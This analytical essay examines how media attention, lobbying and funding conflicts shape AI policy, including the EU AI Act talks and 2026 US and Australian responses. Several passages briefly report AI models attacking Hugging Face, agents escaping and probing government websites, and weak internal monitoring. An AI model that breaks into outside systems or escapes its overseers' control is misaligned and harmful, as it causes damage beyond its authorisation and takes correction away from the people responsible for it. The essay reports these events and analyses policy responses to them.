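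Lobbying explains what is in the rules better than why they survived. In March 2023, the Parliament's lead negotiators proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Members reported 67 meetings about AI that month, the most of any month that year. The Parliament then moved to lighter duties for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, counted 277 meetings about AI by mid-October, two-thirds of them with companies and trade associations. These figures measure access, and some members may have listened without agreeing. Bertuzzi thinks big technology companies now have such a bad reputation in Brussels that their opposition to a measure can unite politicians behind it. He considers national governments the strongest lobbyists. Mistral, a French AI company, had a former minister as an adviser and could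 get its views into the French government's position.

The December 2023 deal kept rules for all general-purpose models and added stricter ones for models that pose a systemic risk. No negotiator has publicly said that a Euractiv article changed their position. Euractiv's reporting probably helped outside groups direct their objections to the right governments while there was still time, but the Parliament's determination better explains the result. Interviews with German officials would be a good way to test this, since they received the experts' letter and Germany eventually accepted the deal.

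### What governments did in late 2026

The dates and the earlier record suggest that most of the official actions that followed the intrusions and the September warnings had causes other than news coverage.

| Official act | Date in 2026 | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry into AI companies | Began before 21 July | Existing plans |
| Senate inquiry into OpenAI | September | The Hugging Face intrusion |
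| Trump's rejection of guardrails | By 14 September | Existing policy |
| US-China dialogue on AI | 25 September | Existing plans |
| White House accord with AI companies | 29 September | Coverage, together with the companies' interests |
| Australian hearing | 6 October | The Medicare breach |
| California's shutdown and monitoring proposals | November | Existing plans |

The FTC, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, confirmed its inquiry to Reuters on 30 September, when AI was constantly in the news. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, so neither that admission nor the September warnings can have prompted it. The New York Post told the public about an inquiry that was already under way.

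House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face intrusion, and Senator Josh Hawley later opened an inquiry into it. They might have acted without any news coverage, because OpenAI and Hugging Face had both published accounts of the attack. Hawley opened his inquiry the week Coxon resigned, so the public alarm may have affected his timing. OpenAI's damaging technical report had also come out about two weeks earlier.

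OpenAI itself told the Australian government about the Medicare breach, so news coverage did not start the official response. But the coverage publicly embarrassed OpenAI over its delay, which probably made it harder for the company to send anyone less senior than its chief strategy officer to the hearing.

California's proposals of November 2026 continue years of work on AI safety, including SB 1047 and then the state's transparency law. The intrusions may still have influenced the content of the proposals, since an emergency shutdown is an obvious response to an AI agent that has escaped.

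The US-China dialogue also had earlier origins. The Chinese president's visit was already scheduled, and the Wall Street Journal had reported months before that the two governments were considering official talks. The resulting agreement, described in Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), included a channel for reporting AI incidents, which the summer's intrusions might explain. Coverage may have influenced little more than the American name for the talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's government called them an AI dialogue.

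News coverage can prompt questions to a politician without changing his position, as President Trump's response shows. Reporters asked him about slowing down AI development the day after Amodei's essay. He rejected guardrails, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). This was consistent with his argument about beating China and his decision to revoke Biden's order on his first day in office.

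Two weeks later, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The case that news coverage led to government action is strongest for this accord. The president had just said that he saw no need for guardrails, so the accord seems less likely than the talks with China to have been planned already. His economic adviser had promised meetings on AI while the September essay was in the news. But the companies had their own reasons to sign, because a voluntary agreement could make binding rules seem less urgent. Records of who first proposed the accord, and when, would help distinguish these explanations.

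### Attention and bad policy

Even when coverage leads to official action, the action may not make AI safer. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. It estimates that $1 of preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. Politicians therefore gain more from responding to a visible disaster than from preventing one. If voters treat AI the same way, a senator will get more credit for questioning OpenAI after a break-in than for funding the inspectors who might have prevented it.

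The White House accord could be this kind of gesture. It gave the president and six companies something to announce, and a company that breaks it faces no fine. The accord would change developers' incentives very little if the audits stay private. It could have some effect if the auditors publish their findings, because reporters and customers could then punish a company that failed its audit.

Attention can also make legislators hurry. Bertuzzi said EU negotiators were under intense political pressure to finish the AI Act and bargained for 36 hours over three days. Some were too exhausted to remember what they had agreed 12 hours earlier, and some articles had no agreed text when the politicians announced their deal. France and Germany had asked for more time that week. Bertuzzi took this as a tactic to derail the law, and it may have been, but the unfinished deal left lawyers to settle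 details that affected what the rules would require.

Alarm about AI can produce measures that speed up the race. A story about a powerful new model might persuade one official to require tests and another to subsidise American developers so that China does not build the next one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, subsidies would reduce safety if they narrowed the gap between competitors who were already close.

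Finally, interest may fade before a rule takes effect. When the EU agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, Bertuzzi expected most of it to apply in 2026. By then, governments and the Parliament were negotiating amendments. Bertuzzi's *EU policymakers fall short of agreeing on AI Act amendments* (2026) reported that 12 hours of talks had failed in April. The Council of the EU announced an agreement on 7 May. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments became law on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

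The delay took effect six days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. AI was in the news, but the coverage was about escaped agents, while the postponed duties covered uses such as hiring. Companies had kept following the details of the law. According to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025. Lobbyists can follow a law through years of technical meetings, long after most newspapers have stopped covering it.

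### Reporting for officials

Some people conclude that specialist reporting matters more than mass coverage. A few hundred officials, advisers and campaigners may decide what an AI law requires, and they need details that the evening news does not report, such as which clause has changed and who wants to change it back.

The strongest support for this view comes from the AI Act negotiations. In October 2023, the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier of rules for the most capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained a Microsoft paper, dated four days before that report, that argued for limiting the rules to such models. Microsoft evidently had good sources inside the talks. Most charities and academics did not, so a reporter with leaked drafts could give them some of the information Microsoft already had.

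Interest groups could not always make equal use of this coverage. During the same negotiations, Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of provisions. A small charity that reads about a new clause on Monday may have nobody free to draft an alternative by Wednesday. Specialist reporters also depend on lobbyists as sources. Chaques Bonafont and García-García, who study which groups appear in news about EU AI rules, note that earlier research found a bias towards a few wealthy groups, usually linked to business.

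Mass coverage can show officials that the public knows about a problem, which a specialist article cannot do. Eisensee and Strömberg found that national television news changed the decisions of officials who could have read about the same disasters in diplomatic reports. The ambassadors presumably knew about the disasters in the countries where they worked. Coverage seems to have mattered because it showed them, or their superiors in Washington, that the American public knew too.

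The two kinds of reporting can also be hard to separate. Supporters of AI journalism say that Ian Hogarth's Financial Times article on the race to "God-like AI" helped create the political will for Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce. Its influence might have come through the officials and investors who read the Financial Times, or through a wider readership, since it was among the paper's most popular articles that year.

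Specialist reporting is probably more useful once officials have decided to make a law, because a small number of people then settle the law's details. It is less likely to persuade officials to begin, or to accept requirements that powerful companies oppose. By the time of the AI Act negotiations, the European Parliament had already decided to legislate. In Washington in September 2026, the president had not, and there was no draft law whose details specialist reporting could clarify.

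## Who pays for, owns and supplies AI news

Readers rarely pay the full cost of the specialist reporting that officials rely on. AI companies, charitable foundations and campaigners pay some of the rest, and several publishers are in court against companies they cover. Both the funding and the lawsuits create conflicts of interest, because they give people who inform the public a reason to want it to believe a particular thing. Those people are biased only if that reason changes what they publish. Similarly, a judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict of interest at its trial even if she rules fairly.

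Funding biases an outlet's coverage only if the funder wants the coverage to lean a certain way, the funder has some means of influencing it, and the articles differ from what the outlet would have published without the money. Critics often treat the financial tie alone as proof of bias. It is usually easy to find out what a funder wants, but much harder to show that the funder's wishes changed an article.

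### Licences and lawsuits

AI developers pay publishers for the right to use their articles in model training or chatbot answers. By 26 November 2026, Everything-PR (2026), a public relations site, had counted more than 40 publisher deals, though both parties have confirmed only a minority. Press Gazette, a trade publication, cites reports from 2024 that OpenAI was offering news organisations $1 million to $5 million a year. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, reportedly got more than $250 million from OpenAI over five years, and later agreed a deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year. Amazon reportedly pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR).

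Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) describes how publishers take money from some AI companies while suing others. Press Gazette's list, which runs to the end of May 2026, includes these examples:

| Publisher | Has deals with | Is suing |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Amazon | OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity |
| News Corp | OpenAI, Meta | Perplexity |
| The Guardian | OpenAI, Google | Cohere |
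| Vox Media | OpenAI | Cohere |
| CNN | Meta | Perplexity |

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, accusing them of copying millions of articles to train ChatGPT. The companies reply that training is fair use, an exception in American copyright law, because it turns the articles into something new that does not compete with them. Internal messages that came out in September 2026 undercut the claim about competition. The head of ChatGPT had called OpenAI's products "largely substitutive" and an "existential threat" to publishers, according to Arab News' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives’ quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense*. The Trump administration had backed the AI companies earlier that month. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers, who claim rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting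 in November for a ruling on whether either side could win without a trial.

A victory could give publishers their strongest leverage yet in licensing negotiations, according to Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*. The sums involved so far are small relative to the Times's revenue. The New York Times Company (2026) reported $4.2 million in AI litigation costs for the first quarter of 2026, about 0.6% of the $712.2 million in revenue that TheWrap's *Cutting Through the Noise* (2026) gives for that quarter. Even at $25 million a year, Amazon's payments would be less than 1% of the Times's revenue.

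The Times has more to lose if people stop visiting its site. Click-through rates to the Times and the Daily News were 83% to 93% lower from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot than from its Bing search engine, according to Microsoft records reported by Digiday. In November the Times' chief executive acknowledged that technology companies were sending less traffic to news sites and said the paper "isn't immune", according to TheWrap's *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines*. Losing traffic gives publishers a reason to resent AI companies even if they have neither licensed their work to them nor sued them.

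That resentment should matter most in stories about copyright and search traffic. An article about escaped AI agents would not help the Times prove that OpenAI copied its work, though it might make politicians less willing to side with OpenAI.

The form of payment affects how much influence a licence could give a developer. The chief executive of the magazine publisher People Inc. said on an earnings call that OpenAI pays his company a lump sum, while Microsoft pays for each use. A developer that owes a lump sum has to pay it whatever the publisher prints, at least until the contract comes up for renewal. One that pays for each use could cut its payments to an outlet whose coverage it disliked by using less of its work, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

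Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) ends with a note disclosing that OpenAI has access to part of Axios' archive, helps fund the outlet's expansion into several cities and supplies it with AI tools. The note also states that Axios has editorial independence. Readers have to take this independence on trust, but the disclosure helps them know which articles to read more sceptically.

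### Foundations that pay for reporters

News organisations have little money for slow work such as investigations. Filan (2025) discusses this constraint with Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, in the podcast interview *38.4*. Both AI companies and people who worry about AI have offered to help.

OpenAI and Microsoft have mostly paid for technology. In October 2024 they committed $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits for their products to a programme at regional newspapers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). Each newspaper received $500,000 to hire a fellow for two years to work on AI projects to help its business. These fellows do not report on OpenAI, but the money could still make a publisher reluctant to offend the company, especially if the newspaper comes to depend on tools paid for with the credits.

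The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays people to report on AI and publishes Transformer. In a 2025 appeal for donations, it described a fellowship with a stipend of up to $70,000 and a nine-month placement at an outlet such as Bloomberg, The Guardian or Time. It had arranged 25 placements since 2022 and wanted another $6.4 million to expand.

Tarbell's largest backers have a clear interest in how the public thinks about AI. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute among its funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, manages money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy announced a $575,000 grant for Tarbell's fellowship under the category "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic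 risk reduction". Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good* shows that the grant later grew to $999,000.

In its appeal, Tarbell also lists journalists' scepticism about large risks from AI among the reasons newsrooms will probably cover AI badly. It says they are sceptical because few of them have studied the evidence. That may be true, but some people who have studied the evidence remain sceptical, and a programme that treats their doubts as a problem is not neutral.

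Funders can influence coverage without editing it, because they choose which subjects and reporters to pay for. In June 2026 Tarbell offered grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for stories on six subjects, including frontier AI companies, AI in the military and AI in China, according to *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026). A reporter covering AI and cancer screening would need other funding. Creative Writing News reports that the panel judging applications included an editor at the Wall Street Journal, the founder of the newsletter Platformer, and Hashim, who works for Tarbell.

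### The complaint to NBC

In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofit organisations that criticised it. According to Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, OpenAI then complained privately to NBC that Tarbell had paid the reporter, and that one of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, was among the organisations in the story. NBC then added a note disclosing the connection.

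NBC should have published the note with the story, since readers could not weigh a tie they didn't know about. The stricter *Editorial Policies* of the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, required staff with a direct financial interest in a story to stand aside or, in rare cases, to work on it with a note attached. But OpenAI complained about who had paid for the reporting, which does not determine whether the threats were real, and Tani does not describe the company as disputing the facts.

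Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* goes further, charging that Tarbell buys coverage that treats a promising technology as "a slow-motion apocalypse". But $7,600 is less than six weeks' pay at the top fellowship stipend, so it looks more like the cost of a reporter's time than a bribe. Tani makes a milder and stronger case. He credits Tarbell's fellows with scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic, but thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with an ideological view, because trust in the media is already so low. Semafor, where he works, took on a Tarbell fellow for several weeks and published none of their work.

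Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that neither his organisation nor its donors direct coverage, and that OpenAI was attacking the funding to avoid answering the findings. He said much the same in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. People at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media confirmed to Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several fellows have interviewed, wrote beneath Tarbell's appeal that they had usually read his papers, asked critical questions and made fewer mistakes than other reporters. He was recommending a $10,000 donation at the time, so he wasn't disinterested, but an outsider could count the factual errors.

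Funders outside AI safety also have views on how AI should be covered. The Ford Foundation gave the Pulitzer Center $525,000 to train 1,000 journalists in covering AI, with the stated aim of turning policy debate towards "real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios". Tarbell's funders want nearly the opposite. Anyone who objects to Tarbell because its funders have views should also object to this grant.

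Transformer says in its *Editorial standards and ethics* that there is a real chance of AI transforming society and putting it at serious risk. It names Coefficient Giving as its main funder, promises to disclose the connection when it reports on its funders, refuses advertising and forbids staff to own shares in companies they cover. Reporters must also disclose romantic and financial ties, but not friendships. The exception for friendships is understandable, but it matters more in a field as small as AI safety, where a reporter may know many of the people in a story.

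Coefficient Giving also has links to companies that Transformer covers. According to Transformer, the foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Coefficient Giving might therefore have reasons to favour one developer over another, which readers would not realise if they knew only that it funds work on catastrophic risk.

### Company-owned shows and interested commentators

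On 2 April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily three-hour talk show about technology and business. Drop Media's *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN to expand AI industry dialogue* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI paid hundreds of millions of dollars. TBPN earned about $5 million from advertising in 2025 and expected more than $30 million in 2026, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Net Influencer's *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN to expand AI communications strategy* (2026). Even $200 million would be 40 times the 2025 figure but only about seven times the 2026 forecast, so the price alone doesn't prove that OpenAI was paying for influence.

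When OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying the tech talk show TBPN, it promised that the show would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. But it also placed the show in its strategy department, under its chief political strategist, Chris Lehane, and said it would use the team's talent for its marketing. Jordi Hays, one of the hosts, described the sale as "moving from commentary to real impact" in how people understand the technology. Altman wrote that he did not expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026). They may not, but their manager now works for the company they discuss, and employees can avoid a subject without being told to.

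A commentary in Fortune (2026) defends such purchases. It accepts that the conflict of interest is a valid concern, but points out that few people object when one media company buys another. It also argues that a technology company can preserve quality if its business depends on doing so. That argument is stronger for a show about software than for one that covers its owner, because TBPN's audience might forgive weak coverage of OpenAI if the interviews with other companies' leaders stayed good. Google's Gemini had also sponsored the show, so OpenAI bought a programme that a competitor had used to reach customers.

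Commentators can have a financial stake in AI even if they don't work for a media company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay urged America to build AI before China, started a hedge fund soon afterwards. Transformer reports that the fund manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, which would profit from the spending he recommended. He might have invested this way because he sincerely believes his predictions, so the fund is a reason to check his arguments but doesn't refute them. David Sacks, who told Anthropic to stop claiming purely altruistic motives, is an investor in its competitor xAI, according to Transformer.

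The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements in 2025 warning that America was in an AI race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, also comments on politicians such as Bernie Sanders. A reporter who describes him only as the head of an advocacy group leaves out the most useful fact for readers, which is that Meta funds the group. Readers also need to know who funds the groups behind safety campaigns when reporters quote their staff, such as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute.

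### Access to companies

Reporters also depend on AI companies for interviews, early use of new models and answers before a deadline. Access journalism is reporting that is less critical of its subjects in order to keep this access. It involves no payment, so a list of an outlet's funders won't show it.

Some newsroom rules are meant to limit companies' influence on coverage. Transformer's reporters do not let people approve their quotes or read drafts, and they pay their own travel costs to cover company events. They may check technical details with a source, and they sometimes send questions before an interview. These rules protect the text of an article, but a company can still give its next interview to someone friendlier.

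Access should therefore matter most for product launches, when only the company has the news, and less for investigations, where reporters can get information from leaked documents, worried employees or the victims of an intrusion. Vox did not need OpenAI's help to expose the company's exit agreements. Researchers could test this by checking whether reporters who get early access to a model publish fewer of its faults than those who wait for its public release.

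### Whether the coverage differs

A licensing deal with OpenAI does not prevent a news organisation from publishing damaging stories about the company. The Wall Street Journal, whose owner News Corp has such a deal, revealed that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A Journal commentary included in Kommersant's review of the foreign press argued that employees' warnings were themselves evidence that the risks of continuing without regulation could be colossal. Axios and the Associated Press also have licensing deals with OpenAI, but Axios reported on fear among the company's staff, and the Associated Press reported on OpenAI's agents probing government websites. These cases can't show whether editors dropped other damaging stories.

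By contrast, the New York Times might be expected to be hostile to OpenAI, which it is suing. It has published damaging stories about the company, including the one about two employees who warned executives of poor monitoring. Those stories are consistent with hostility, but a hostile newspaper can still be accurate, and the Times had seen some of the messages. In an opinion column in The Blaze, Bernice Harvey accuses the Times of portraying Amodei as a champion of safety and favouring policies that suit Anthropic. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, does pay the Times for its articles, which could give the newspaper a reason to favour Anthropic. But the Times also published the Copenhagen biologist's challenge to Anthropic's enzyme discovery, which it would have been less likely to do if it were protecting the company.

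A better test would track many outlets before and after they signed a deal, and compare their coverage of the same events with that of outlets that signed earlier, later or never. It should count the stories each outlet skipped and rate the tone of those it published. But publishers chose when to sign, so a newspaper might have become friendlier to AI before it took the money. A similar test of Tarbell could compare its fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, much as Johnson compared employers on either side of OSHA's cutoff.

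Until someone does this, disclosure is the most practical protection. Jessica Huseman, editorial director of the nonprofit election news outlet Votebeat, told CJR that a public list of donors also helps a newsroom's own staff, who can check it if their outlet suddenly publishes something out of character. The Examination, another nonprofit newsroom, names every donor of $5,000 or more a year and gives none of them the right to review an article.

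### Where the state controls the press

In China, the main conflict of interest lies with the government, which promotes and regulates AI and also controls the most important news outlets. Transformer cites an article in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, in which the state's top economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The agency is responsible for economic growth and wanted businesses to adopt AI.

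Chinese state media do mention AI's dangers. In the article that Kommersant translated, the Global Times, another party newspaper, acknowledged that AI might escape human control and called this a challenge for all humanity. It then used the risk to argue against American restrictions, saying that shutting Chinese companies out of the world's AI industry would make a loss of control more likely. The translated passages do not criticise any Chinese developer. One article is weak evidence about China's press as a whole, but it is consistent with the 2024 study that found state-aligned writers almost never presented AI as a risk.

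Some people may conclude that critical reporting handicaps American companies. If the press makes them spend longer on testing, Chinese rivals that face no such pressure could catch up. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this worry some support, because in it a leader that takes more care than its lead allows can lose to a more reckless rival.

The worry applies only if both sides are trying to win a close race, and China's government has not clearly joined one. It also applies only to precautions that would greatly reduce a developer's lead. Removing a threat from an exit agreement doesn't slow a developer down, and setting up a test properly slows it very little. The worry is more serious when reporters press a company to stop training for months.

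Chinese developers also face some scrutiny from abroad. Anyone can download and test DeepSeek's R1, and foreign customers can read the results. This scrutiny covers only released models. If an unreleased one broke into outside computers, a foreign reporter would have far fewer employees and court records to consult than in the United States. The Chinese government can discipline a company without the press's help, but it must first learn what happened, and a company that fears punishment has good reason to hide it.

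State control can also make the other side more afraid. Fear of a missile gap grew partly because Soviet secrecy left Americans to guess, and a reassuring article in a party newspaper would not have convinced them. If Chinese developers are careful, or further behind than US officials think, independent reporting from China would be more believable evidence of it than articles in the Global Times. Tarbell has placed a fellow at the South China Morning Post in Hong Kong and offers grants for stories about Chinese AI, but such reporting has its own conflicts of interest. Alibaba, one of China's leading AI developers, bought the newspaper in 2016, and Chinese officials could dismiss an unwelcome story as the work of American donors.
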